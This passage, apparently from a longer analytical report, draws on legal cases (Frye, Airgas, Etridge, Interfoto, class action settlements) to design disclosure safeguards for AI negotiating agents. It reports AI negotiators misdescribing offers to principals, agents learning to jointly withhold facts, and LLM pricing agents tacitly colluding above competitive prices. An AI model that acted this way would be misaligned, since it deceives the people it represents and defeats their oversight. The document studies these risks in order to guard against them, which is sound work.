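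The principal also needs to learn of an offer before it expires. Frye's preliminary hearing was on January 4, a week after the offers had expired. If the prosecutor had read them out that day, Frye would have learned what his lawyer had done, but he could not have insisted on either bargain. A log entry has the same weakness if the principal checks the log only when a deal is ready for approval. If the agent breaks off talks and no deal follows, that principal won't see the entry at all.

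### The bid for Airgas

Company boards also negotiate for people who cannot easily watch them. A board can usually keep a private takeover proposal to itself, but the bidder can respond with a *tender offer*, a public offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders at a stated price. Under US securities rules, the board then has ten business days to tell shareholders whether it recommends accepting or rejecting the offer, is neutral, or cannot take a position, and to give its reasons. If the bidder asks, the company must either send the bidder's documents to shareholders or give the bidder a shareholder list.

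Other rules limit the pressure on shareholders to sell quickly. Before Congress changed the law in 1968, a bidder could set a deadline of a few days and buy from whoever came first. Now a tender offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, shareholders can withdraw their shares while it is open, and the bidder must pay everyone the highest price it pays anyone. So a shareholder loses nothing by taking time to read the board's reply.

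Air Products, an American producer of industrial gases, used this route to pursue Airgas, a distributor of bottled gases. It approached Airgas's chief executive privately in October 2009, and Airgas's board rejected proposals its shareholders did not know about. In February 2010 Air Products publicly offered $60 a share in cash. It raised the price in stages and in December made what it called its best and final offer of $70 a share.

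Air Products told shareholders that its bid offered guaranteed cash at a large premium to the price of about $43.50 at which Airgas shares had traded before the bid became public. The Airgas board replied that the bidder was taking advantage of a price depressed by the recession. The board expected profits to rise as the economy recovered and the company's investments paid off, and it valued the shares at $78 or more. Shareholders had plenty of time to read both cases.

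But they could not simply accept. Airgas had a *poison pill*, a plan that would let other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if a bidder acquired more than a set share of the company. This would make the takeover so expensive that the bid could go ahead only if the board or a court removed the pill. Air Products asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to remove it.

Chancellor William Chandler refused in February 2011. He doubted that a low price alone could threaten shareholders who had so much information, but concluded that Delaware precedent allowed a board to block an offer it believed in good faith was too low. The board was concerned, among other things, that many of the shares now belonged to short-term traders who would take $70 whatever the company might be worth later. Air Products withdrew its bid. In 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, and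 completed the purchase in May 2016.

The board's resistance looks very good in hindsight. A shareholder who took $70 in early 2011 would have needed to earn about 14.5% a year on it to match the later price, not counting the dividends Airgas paid in the meantime. But the higher price also reflected five years of economic recovery, which nobody could have promised, and shareholders bore the risk of waiting. The success of this one case doesn't show that boards are usually right to resist.

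Better evidence that the board was giving honest advice came before the ruling. In September 2010, shareholders elected three directors nominated by the bidder, Air Products. These directors were unlikely to favour the existing management, but after joining the board and seeing the company's own forecasts, they agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low. A principal who can't tell whether their agent is being wise or stubborn in refusing an offer could get similar reassurance from a reviewer who has no tie to the agent and can see its reasons.

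### A direct channel for offers

The Airgas case complicates the argument for telling the principal everything. Without the poison pill, the shareholders might well have sold for $70, and a principal who hears about every offer may accept one that their agent was right to refuse. But a person selling a car knows things that their agent may not. Suppose the agent turns down $11,500 because it sees a 60% chance of finding a buyer at $12,500 within a month, and expects $10,500 otherwise. Waiting would bring in $11,700 on average, so the refusal is reasonable. But a seller who has to pay rent on Friday might still prefer $11,500 now, and may not have thought to tell the agent about the rent.

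The principal should therefore see the offer together with the agent's reasons for opposing it, as shareholders do in a tender offer. The principal would then see the counterparty's own figures, which would also help when an agent passes on an offer but misdescribes it, as some did in the tests of AI negotiators. The agent's reasons should stay private, like the advice in an own-side summary. Airgas could not keep its reasons private because it had to address thousands of shareholders in public, so Air Products also learned from its reply that the board wanted at least $78.

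The channel should carry only offers that the counterparty must honour until a stated date. Otherwise a vendor could claim, when it was too late to accept, that the firm's agent had turned down an offer of $270,000, to make the firm distrust an agent that bargains well. The duty in *Frye* is similarly limited to formal offers. Two AI agents can exchange dozens of proposals in a few minutes, and a principal who received all of them would soon stop reading. A workable rule would be to notify the principal when a binding offer is about to lapse unanswered, when the agent is about to end the talks, or when an earlier offer was better than the deal awaiting approval.

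A counterparty that can choose when to use the channel would report only the offers it still liked. Suppose the vendor offered the software for $270,000 last week and the firm's agent has since agreed to pay $300,000. The vendor now has a reason to hide the lower offer. Written offers help most in this case. If the platform files a copy of each binding offer for the principal when the vendor makes it, the vendor can't withhold that copy after the talks turn in its favor.

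To protect the principal from pressure, the message should follow a fixed form with no room for argument, and the offer should stay open long enough for the agent to reply. Twenty business days would be too long for a used car, but a day might be reasonable. The counterparty should receive only confirmation that the principal has seen the offer. If the principal could answer directly, the counterparty might use a few friendly questions to learn the most the principal would pay, which is the kind of unadvised disclosure the no-contact rule exists to prevent. Any answer should go through the agent, with a record the principal can check.

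None of this gives the counterparty a reason to reveal what the principal would lose in a deal. Air Products wanted to buy the shares, so it argued that $70 was a good price. Shareholders heard from their own board what they might lose by selling.

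## Bank guarantees and onerous clauses, where the counterparty must explain the cost

English law gives some counterparties a financial reason to explain what a deal could cost the other side. A bank that takes a guarantee from a borrower's wife may be unable to enforce it if nobody made the risk clear to her, and a supplier may be unable to collect an unusually harsh charge that it left in the small print.

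### A wife who guarantees her husband's debts

Suppose a man's business needs a larger overdraft, and the bank wants more security than he can offer. He asks his wife to *guarantee* the debt, which means promising to pay if the business can't, and to put up her share of the family home as security. She gets nothing from the bank in return. Most of what she knows about the loan comes from her husband, who wants it badly. She is much like a principal who depends on their own agent's summary, with the bank as the counterparty.

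*Undue influence* means obtaining someone's agreement by abusing their trust. If a husband obtained the guarantee in this way, or by misleading his wife about the loan, it seems unfair to hold her to it. But the bank may have known nothing about this. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take reasonable steps to make her understand the risk. If it doesn't, the court treats it as though it had known of any wrong the husband committed.

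The Lords wanted someone from the bank to meet the wife in private. Banks refused, because customers often claimed in later disputes that a branch manager had promised to keep supporting the business. Banks relied instead on a solicitor, often the husband's own, to explain the documents and confirm in writing that he had done so.

Wives kept ending up in court, and in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001) the Lords heard eight appeals together. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, set out what a bank must do if it relies on a solicitor's advice:

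1. The bank writes to the wife herself. It explains that a solicitor acting for her must confirm that he has told her what the documents could mean for her in practice, and that afterwards she won't be able to dispute that they bind her.
2. The wife names the solicitor. She may choose her husband's, but the bank waits for her own answer before it goes ahead.
3. The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts. These normally include the purpose of the new loan, its amount and terms, what the husband already owes, his current overdraft limit and a copy of any written application.
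4. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled his wife or that she isn't acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
5. The bank obtains the solicitor's written confirmation.

The husband has to agree to the third step because his finances are confidential. If he refuses, the transaction cannot go ahead.

The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband and explain in ordinary language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He tells her how much she could owe, and that the bank might later lend her husband more without asking her. He also makes clear that the choice is hers and asks whether she wants him to negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on her liability. He generally cannot veto her decision, so she may still sign a guarantee he considers unwise.

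If a bank skips these steps and the wife proves that her husband deceived or unduly influenced her, a court can set aside the guarantee she gave the bank. If the bank takes the steps but the solicitor advises her badly, the bank can usually enforce the guarantee, and she has to sue the solicitor. The exception is a bank that knew, or should have realised, that she hadn't received proper advice.

The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) shows that a small part of a loan can trigger the duty. In 2013 the bank lent a couple £384,000, of which £39,500, about a tenth, was to pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The county court found that he had unduly influenced his partner, Catherine Waller-Edwards, but three courts held that the bank had no such duty because this was mainly joint borrowing. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the duty arises if any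 more than trivial amount goes to clear one partner's debts, because the bank can see this on the face of the transaction.

A duty to write a cost summary would benefit from an equally clear trigger. It could apply to any contract with a charge beyond the stated price, since a program can detect such charges. A trigger based on whether the principal trusts their own agent too much would be much harder for a vendor's AI to apply.

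### When the explanation becomes a formality

Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* argued that independent legal advice was a fiction and the whole system a charade. Lord Hobhouse, one of the judges, had some sympathy with this argument. He said that a solicitor's involvement had too often been a formality, or had even added weight to the husband's wishes. Some solicitors had no information except the documents awaiting signature. Lord Hobhouse also quoted a lecture by another judge, Sir Peter Millett, who said that banks almost always knew they were wrong to assume that the wife had received adequate advice.

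These criticisms concern the practice before 2001, and Lord Hobhouse thought the new steps would give wives a reasonable chance of protection. The problem was common. Auchmuty's feminist rewriting of the judgment, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, notes that even before *O'Brien* there had been eleven decisions on the subject in eight years. The Law Society's guidance for solicitors, *Undue influence*, warns that proper advice is likely to take several chargeable hours.

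The new steps left one weakness in place, because the bank can usually enforce the guarantee once it has the solicitor's confirmation, whether or not the wife understood what she heard. A vendor that had to deliver a cost summary would similarly want proof of delivery, and might be satisfied if the principal clicked "I have read this" after three seconds.

Still, the *Etridge* steps divide the work sensibly, with the bank supplying the facts and someone who acts for the wife explaining them to her. A vendor's AI could likewise send its figures to an assistant that works only for the principal. The vendor should contact the principal directly, and the principal should then choose the assistant, because a negotiating agent trying to get its deal approved might recommend one that won't examine the deal closely.

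The bank must also disclose facts that are not in the guarantee, such as the husband's existing debts. A hired reviewer lacks this kind of information. The software vendor's equivalent would be an anonymized record of what similar customers ended up paying.

### Interfoto and the red hand

The bank's duty covers the ordinary risks of a guarantee. Another English rule covers unusual terms, and it applies to businesses as well as private people. In *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd*, decided in 1987 and reported in 1989, an advertising agency had borrowed 47 photographic transparencies for a presentation. The delivery note listed nine conditions, which nobody at the agency read. One set a fee of £5 a day, plus tax, for each transparency kept longer than 14 days. The agency returned the transparencies after about four weeks, and the library billed it £3,783.50.

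The Court of Appeal held that the fee was not part of the contract. A business that wants to rely on a particularly onerous or unusual term has to draw the other side's attention to it, and the library had not done so. The court allowed a reasonable charge of £3.50 per transparency per week, or £164.50 a week for the whole set. This was a tenth of the £1,645 a week due under the library's clause.

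Lord Denning said in a 1956 case that the more unreasonable a clause is, the greater the notice it needs, and that some clauses would need red ink and "a red hand" pointing to them. Sharples and Wakefield, in *A cautionary tale on the perils of burying onerous terms*, link this remark to *Blu-Sky Solutions v Be Caring* (2021), in which a company ordered 800 mobile phone connections and then cancelled. The supplier's terms set a cancellation charge of £225 per connection, or £180,000 in all. Pickervance (2021), in *Hidden "onerous" term not included into B2B contract*, describes the charge as out of proportion to any reasonable estimate of the supplier's loss.

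The customer had signed a form saying that it had read the terms on the supplier's website, although it hadn't. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), the High Court held that the standard terms as a whole were part of the contract but the cancellation charge was not, because the supplier had not done enough to point it out. A vendor that buries a harsh charge might therefore be unable to enforce it, even if the principal clicked "I have read this".

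The rule protects only people who would act on a warning, because a prominent warning can make even a very bad term binding. Lord Justice Bingham assumed, with some reluctance, that the library could have enforced its fee if it had brought the fee fairly to the agency's attention. Both judges thought the fee might also be an unlawful penalty, but nobody had argued the point.

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers further protection, because an unfair term does not bind them. However, a court generally can't review the main subject of the contract or the price for fairness if the relevant term is *transparent* and *prominent*. A transparent term uses plain and intelligible language and, if written, is legible. A prominent term is presented so that an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful would be aware of it. A trader who hides a charge therefore exposes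 it to a fairness review that the trader might have avoided by displaying it clearly. A private person who buys a car from a dealer has this protection, but the software firm does not, because it is a business.

Displaying terms prominently on a screen may achieve little. In the leading recent case, *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), a lottery player who thought she had won £1 million argued in the Court of Appeal that the operator's online terms did not bind her. Travers Smith's *Drafting B2C contracts* explains that the operator had to do what was reasonably sufficient to bring its terms to her notice. She lost. Brabners' *Losing out on a £1m lottery win* reports that the court also rejected her argument that the terms were unfair, finding them clearly drafted and well signposted through hyperlinks. Yet the court accepted that most people won't read small print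 before they click, which it called a "fact of life" (quoted in Deka Chambers, 2024). Sharrock-Mason, in *Court of Appeal Considers Incorporation of Terms Into Online Contracts*, points out that the court deliberately laid down no general principles for online contracts, and supports a judge's suggestion that the Law Commission review this area.

### The software contract when unlisted charges are void

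Suppose the software vendor could collect only the extra charges listed in its cost summary. If it left out the $80,000 in export and renewal charges, it would earn $10,000 instead of $90,000.

| | Vendor earns | Firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor stays silent and cannot collect the charges | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor discloses, halves the charges, and the firm signs | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

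The vendor now earns more by disclosing the charges. The rule acts as a *concealment penalty*, a form of the concealment cost that Kartik and colleagues studied, so it should work best when the principal has a second source of information. The firm would do best if the vendor forgot to list the charges, because it would then pay only $300,000 for the software.

But the $10,000 figure assumes that the vendor always loses an unlisted charge. In practice, a busy accounts department might pay the invoice without checking. If *q* is the chance that the firm notices the charge and successfully refuses to pay, silence earns the vendor on average

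$90,000 − $80,000*q*

This is below $50,000 only if *q* is greater than one half. A vendor that expects most customers to pay whatever it bills will still keep quiet.

A court could also weaken the penalty by being generous to the party that failed to disclose. In *Interfoto* the library lost its fee but received a reasonable charge instead. If a court allowed the software vendor more than $40,000 as a reasonable charge for exports and renewal, the vendor would again earn more by staying silent than by disclosing, even if every customer objected.

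The firm could be less vigilant if the penalty were harsher. Suppose an omission cost the vendor the entire $380,000, much as a bank can lose its whole guarantee. The vendor spends $290,000 providing the software, so this would be a heavy loss, and it would do better to disclose whenever the chance of losing the money was above about 11%. However, a firm that could get three years of free software by finding one missing entry would search very hard for one, and a sensible vendor would respond by listing everything it could think of.

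### Higher prices, vague entries and long lists

The simplest way for the vendor to adapt is to raise the stated price. If it charged $340,000 and nothing extra, it would still earn $50,000 and the firm would still gain $20,000. This may be the best outcome, because the firm can compare a single price with a rival's without studying any clauses. But customers who export little data would subsidize those who export a lot.

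Vague wording is more troublesome. "Fees may apply to data services at our current rates" covers the export charge, but the firm learns almost nothing from it. A charge should therefore count under the rule only if its entry follows the fixed form described earlier and, where the amount varies, gives the formula and the maximum. Lord Hobhouse made a similar complaint about guarantees with no upper limit. Banks had acknowledged that they probably didn't need unlimited guarantees from private individuals, yet the wives in the *Etridge* appeals had signed them. He thought a bank that received one should consider whether anyone had really advised the wife.

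The vendor may also warn about too much. Leaving out a $5,000 charge that has a 1% chance of arising would cost the vendor $50 on average, while adding a line for it costs nothing. The vendor's AI could write 200 such lines in a few seconds, all of them true, with the renewal charge somewhere in the middle. The firm would then have to find the important line itself, which the cost summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

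One answer is Lord Denning's principle that a more severe charge needs more prominent notice, so a severe charge on line 140 has not been given enough. But someone would have to decide how severe each charge is and how prominent it should be.

It would be simpler to make the vendor state the most that the firm will pay over three years at a given level of use, and bar it from collecting more. The vendor would have less reason to pad this total than to pad a list, because a higher total makes the deal look worse. If the vendor adds $60,000 to its $300,000 price to be safe, the firm sees a total of $360,000, which is all the software is worth to it, and has no reason to sign. The total would need a stated rate for extra use, since a firm that exports twice as much as planned should pay more.

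### Do people read disclosures?

All of this assumes that a clear disclosure will affect the principal's decision, which there are good reasons to doubt. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have spent years attacking *mandated disclosure*, which requires businesses and professionals to give people information before they choose. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, an article about their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

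Their case rests partly on volume. They count 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage signing, and Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, mentions the 15,000 words an iTunes customer faces before buying a 99-cent song. Every new disclosure also takes attention away from the others.

They also argue that people often don't want to make careful decisions. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, describes some of their evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour deciding how to invest their retirement savings. Richard Posner, a federal judge, admitted signing his home loan documents without reading them. People who hand a negotiation to an AI agent probably do so to avoid this sort of work, and may be even less inclined to read.

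Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that a complicated choice remains complicated however short the form is. The annual percentage rate, which expresses the cost of a loan as one number, helps a borrower compare two similar 30-year mortgages, but it doesn't settle whether a cheaper loan with a penalty for early repayment is better than a more expensive one without. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also expect lawmakers to keep adding to any form that starts out short. Congress simplified its consumer credit disclosures in 1980, twelve years after introducing them, and reformers were making the same complaints after the 2008 financial crisis.

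Bubb accepts much of this but thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far in wanting to abandon disclosure. Some disclosures change what people do without teaching them much. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories. A survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the numbers, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. One study estimated that graphic pictures on cigarette packets reduced the share of Canadians who smoke by between 12.1% and 19.6%.

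If a cost summary worked the same way, its position might matter more than its thoroughness. A total of $380,000 beside the deal's approval button could make a manager pause even if they never opened the list of charges.

Bubb also shows the danger of relying on strong impressions. Researchers asked smokers how many smokers out of 100 would die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer is about 50, and only 41.5% guessed too low. A frightening picture that raised everyone's estimate would correct those smokers but make the other 58.5% less accurate. Alarming language in a cost summary would likewise put off principals who already had a fair idea of the cost or overestimated it, whereas a plain figure can correct a mistake in either direction.

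Bubb recommends testing each kind of disclosure and keeping those that work. A fair test of cost summaries would measure which deals people approve. Asking people whether they understood the summary could miss an effect like the one at Starbucks, or detect understanding that didn't affect their decision.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, suggest that policymakers should sometimes face the harder question of which problems need real regulation. A rule that cancels unlisted charges goes some way towards such regulation. A firm that never opens the cost summary still owes nothing for a charge the summary leaves out, provided that somebody or something checks the invoices. Their criticism of disclosure applies in full to listed charges, which the rule makes binding whether or not anybody reads them.

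### Who decides what the summary left out

Courts settled the disputes over guarantees and onerous clauses, and courts can be very slow. Waller-Edwards and her partner took out their loan in 2013, and the Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2025. Few people would go to court over a hidden charge of a few hundred dollars.

A program could do most of the checking of charges. The platform that hosts the negotiation would compare each invoice with the cost summary and hold back any payment that had no matching entry. A vendor that disagreed would then have to make a claim. In *Interfoto* the agency could likewise refuse to pay and leave the library to sue. But if the contract lets the vendor take money from the firm's account automatically, the firm has to notice the charge and sue to get it back, and the chance that the vendor loses the money may fall well below one half.

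Human judgement is needed when the cost summary omits a loss that has no price, such as the firm giving up its right to leave early. An arbitrator could ask whether a reasonable firm in the same position would probably have refused the deal or asked for better terms. But a firm that regrets its contract will say that knowing about any omitted term would have changed its mind. The platform could reduce such arguments by extending the form's required entries to subjects such as termination and limits on liability. Leaving a required entry blank would count as a material omission without further proof, and the firm would have to prove that any other omission was material.

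The arbitrator would need the signed contract, the log of the agents' exchange, and the cost summary exactly as it reached the principal, with the time of delivery. The outcome should not depend on what information the vendor's AI had, because a vendor could then protect itself by giving it as little as possible. The decision in *Interfoto* depended on what the library had done to bring its fee to the agency's attention. A rule for AI agents could likewise hold the vendor responsible for its own terms, whatever its managers had told the software.

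A vendor might point to the log and argue that it met the rule by mentioning the renewal charge to the firm's AI halfway through the bargaining. The law generally treats notice to an agent as notice to the person it represents, though it is less clear how far this applies to software. If an arbitrator accepted the argument, the rule would not protect the principals who most need it, those whose own agents leave things out. The platform's terms should say that only delivery to the principal counts, just as a bank has to write to the wife herself.

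The vendor might also claim that the firm already knew about the charge from its own agent's summary. To check this, the arbitrator would have to open that summary, which could reveal the firm's limit to the vendor before the contract comes up for renewal. Under a strict rule, the arbitrator would ignore anything the firm learned elsewhere. This would occasionally excuse a firm from a charge it already knew about, but it would keep the firm's limit private.

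## Class action settlements and AI agents that withhold the same facts

A penalty for omissions works only if someone notices the omission, and the principal's own agent may have as much reason as the vendor not to mention it. *Collusion* means that two sides withhold or shade the same facts in a way that harms a principal, with or without an explicit agreement. American courts often have to check for collusion in *class actions*, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, who may be millions of customers.

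The lawyers who bring the case, known as *class counsel*, act for all the class members much as an AI agent acts for its principal. The company they sue is the counterparty. When the two sides agree on a settlement, class members learn about it from a notice that the two sides usually draft and a judge must approve. Anyone who ignores the notice normally loses the right to sue separately.

By this stage both the company and the class's lawyers want the judge to approve the deal. The company wants to end the case cheaply and cares little who receives its money. Suppose it would pay $1 million, with $750,000 for the class and $250,000 for the lawyers. If the lawyers instead accept $100,000 for the class and $800,000 for themselves, they gain $550,000 and the company saves $100,000. The class loses $650,000, and neither the lawyers nor the company has a reason to point this out.

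### The Bluetooth warning signs

Buyers of Bluetooth headsets complained that Motorola and two other makers had not disclosed the risk of hearing loss from long use at high volume. They asked for the $70 to $150 they said each headset had cost. Under the settlement, the buyers got no money, except for the nine named plaintiffs, who could share up to $12,000. The makers agreed to publish safety information, give $100,000 to four non-profit organisations and pay class counsel up to $800,000 in fees.

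The trial judge approved the deal, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, set the approval aside. Judge Hawkins, in *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), listed three warning signs of collusion, all of which he found in this settlement:

1. The lawyers receive a disproportionate share, or the class gets no money while the lawyers do well. Leaving aside the cost of the notice, fees made up 83.2% of the $962,000 that the makers were willing to pay. The usual benchmark is 25%, or $240,500.
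2. The defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee up to a certain amount, which is called a *clear sailing* agreement. The judge then hears no argument against the fee from the party paying it, and the lawyers may have given up something of the class's in return.
3. Any part of the fee that the judge refuses goes back to the defendant instead of to the class. This is known as a *kicker*. If the judge had cut the fee to $240,500, the makers would have kept the other $559,500.

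The court sent the case back because nobody had explained why the fee was so large, though it did not find that the lawyers had actually betrayed their clients. The two sides said that they had settled the main terms with a neutral mediator before discussing fees, but the court held that a mediator's presence doesn't prove that a settlement is fair. It also doubted the value of the safety information, because the makers had added new warnings to their websites and manuals before the last settlement talks, a fact that neither side had much reason to emphasize.

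Notices reached about 80% of the potential class members. Out of millions of people, 715 opted out and 50 objected. Class members would not have learned what more determined lawyers might have won, even from a notice that reported every term accurately.

### The Subway footlong settlement

In January 2013 an Australian teenager posted a photo of a Subway "Footlong" sandwich that measured 11 inches. American lawyers sued within days. They soon learned that most of the rolls were at least 12 inches long, that the others were generally about a quarter of an inch short, and that every roll started with the same weight of dough. They gave up on damages and settled for Subway's promise that for four years it would measure its bread, check its ovens and display a notice saying that the length may vary.

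The trial judge awarded class counsel $520,000 and gave ten named plaintiffs $500 each. Other customers received nothing. Ted Frank, a Subway customer who ran the Center for Class Action Fairness, had objected that the promise was worthless, and he appealed. Judge Sykes agreed with him in *In re Subway Footlong Sandwich Marketing and Sales Practices Litigation* (2017). She pointed out that customers had the same small chance of getting a short sandwich after the settlement as before it, and that the parties had acknowledged this in the settlement. Frank had a reason to read the terms critically, and he could see the problem without inside information.

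Manatt's *Footlong Litigation to Continue, Despite Settlement Dismissal* reports that the plaintiffs then ended the settlement and promised to publish confidential information that they said would have changed the court's mind. No court tested the claim. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Subway Footlong Sandwich Marketing And Sales Practices Litigation* reports that the plaintiffs dropped the case in late October, about two months after the ruling.

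Subway's customers lost very little, since their claims had no merit and the lawyers' fees came from Subway. A large fee beside a small benefit can mean that the lawyers gave up a good claim in exchange for fees, or that the claim was weak to begin with. Bloomberg Law Reports' *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (2011) warned for this reason that the Bluetooth test could block good settlements along with bad ones. The warning signs are better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof.

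### Judges, state officials and objectors

A class settlement takes effect only if a judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate after a hearing. But the judge depends heavily on the two sides for information. Sykes quotes an earlier decision by the same court, which observed that class counsel want their fees, defendants want to escape liability, and their "friendly presentation" leaves the judge without essential facts. The first judge approved the deal in both the headset case and the sandwich case.

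Until 2018, the federal rule on class settlements, Rule 23(e), gave judges no guidance on what counted as fair, as Russell, Hamilton and Lloyd (2021) explain in *9th Circ Ruling Signals Scrutiny of Class Settlement Fees*. The revised rule lists factors judges should consider, including the lawyers' fees. In *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit relied on the new wording to extend the Bluetooth scrutiny, which had applied only to settlements reached before a judge formally recognised the class, to those reached afterwards. The settlement in that case gave class members less than $1 million and their lawyers $6.83 million in fees and expenses, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit*.

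Government officials can also step in. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, defendants must send a proposed settlement to the appropriate federal and state officials within ten days of filing it in court. The judge must then wait at least 90 days before giving final approval. But the officials have no duty to respond, so this check depends on one of them deciding that the case deserves attention.

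Class members can object, as Frank did, but with at most $150 at stake, few have much reason to spend days studying a settlement. The two sides may also unite against anyone who does object. In the Subway appeal, the plaintiffs and Subway both argued that Frank had no right to be heard, because any cut in the fee would go back to Subway rather than to customers like him. The court rejected this argument because he was challenging the whole settlement, which bound him. The argument might have succeeded if he had challenged only the fee, so a kicker can take away an objector's standing as well as the class's money.

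#### Paying objectors to go away

An objector who appeals can delay a settlement for a year or more, even if the objection is weak. If a year's delay costs class counsel 6% of a $2.5 million fee, or $150,000, they save money by paying the objector $100,000 to drop the appeal. A dishonest objector can appeal just to collect such a payment, a practice lawyers call objector blackmail. An honest objector who has found a real flaw may be tempted by the same offer, and if they accept it, the class loses the only person who was arguing for it.

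In *Pearson v. Target Corp.* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ordered three objectors to give up $130,000 they had received for dropping their appeals against a settlement over dietary supplements. The other class members had gained nothing from those payments.

An amendment to Rule 23 that took effect in December 2018 bars any payment for withdrawing an objection or abandoning an appeal unless the trial judge approves it after a hearing. The earlier rule required permission to withdraw an objection, but it did not regulate payments or cover abandoned appeals. The amendment makes it less profitable to object just to extract a payment, and harder to pay honest objectors to withdraw. It does not add a new reason to object, although a court may award fees to an objector who improves a settlement.

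### How AI agents arrive at the same silence

A buyer's agent and a vendor's AI can omit the same renewal charge from their summaries for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Both agents may have a *shared interest in closing* the deal, as in the software example, where no informed party wanted the charges known. This needs no communication or memory, so it can affect a single sale between agents that never meet again. The Bluetooth signs have close equivalents here, such as a vendor paying the developer of the buyer's agent a commission on each sale or promising not to question the developer's fee. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Affonso on a related risk. Without any agreement, platforms and sellers can each learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents and harm the shopper.

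Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may instead develop *learned coordination*. Suppose a vendor's AI and a purchasing agent handle a hundred renewals together. When the vendor's AI lists every charge, the purchasing agent demands discounts and some deals collapse. When the purchasing agent criticises the vendor's terms, the vendor's AI points out the agent's mistakes. Each could learn that it does better when both say less.

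With *shared errors*, both agents misread the renewal clause in the same way, and neither is hiding anything. They may make the same mistake because they run on the same model, as the two sides did in Project Deal.

### Learned coordination in pricing experiments

Experiments on sellers' prices provide the clearest evidence that AI agents can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Fish and colleagues showed in 2024 that two GPT-4 agents could keep prices above the competitive level over 300 rounds without being told to coordinate. In their notes to themselves, the agents mentioned a fear of price wars.

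Lee's own experiment has four sellers and uses cheap models from four companies. In each of 200 rounds, the agents set their prices after seeing everyone's prices and their own profits from up to 20 previous rounds. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and scored profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopoly would earn.

| Models setting prices | Average score | Runs that settled on stable prices |
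|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

In most runs, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, so its negative score does not mean that they got a bargain.

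Mixing suppliers made little difference overall. The average score was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be chance. The market with one model of each kind did much better for customers than the average single-model market, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures.

Differences in agents' objectives and access to data may affect collusion more than differences in brand. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents pursuing long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the markup was 21%.

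How a company sets up the model also affects its pricing. In experiments by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026), agents that set a new price each round after reading the full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that updated their pricing less often, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices.

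These experiments concern rival sellers, not agents on opposite sides of a contract. A seller can also see when a rival undercuts it, whereas an agent may never find out what the other side wrote to the principal. That makes it harder for agents to learn to withhold the same facts, and the result from Keppo and colleagues on limited data suggests keeping each summary hidden from the other side's agent. But a right of reply requires showing the agent what the other's summary disclosed. A principal who deals with the same vendor every month might therefore allow replies only when the two accounts conflict.

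### When different models make the same mistake

If a buyer's agent and the vendor's AI each miss a clause in 10% of contracts, and their errors are independent, both will miss it in 1% of contracts. If the vendor's AI instead misses the clause in half the contracts where the buyer's agent does, both will miss it in 5%.

Several studies have found that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question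 wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

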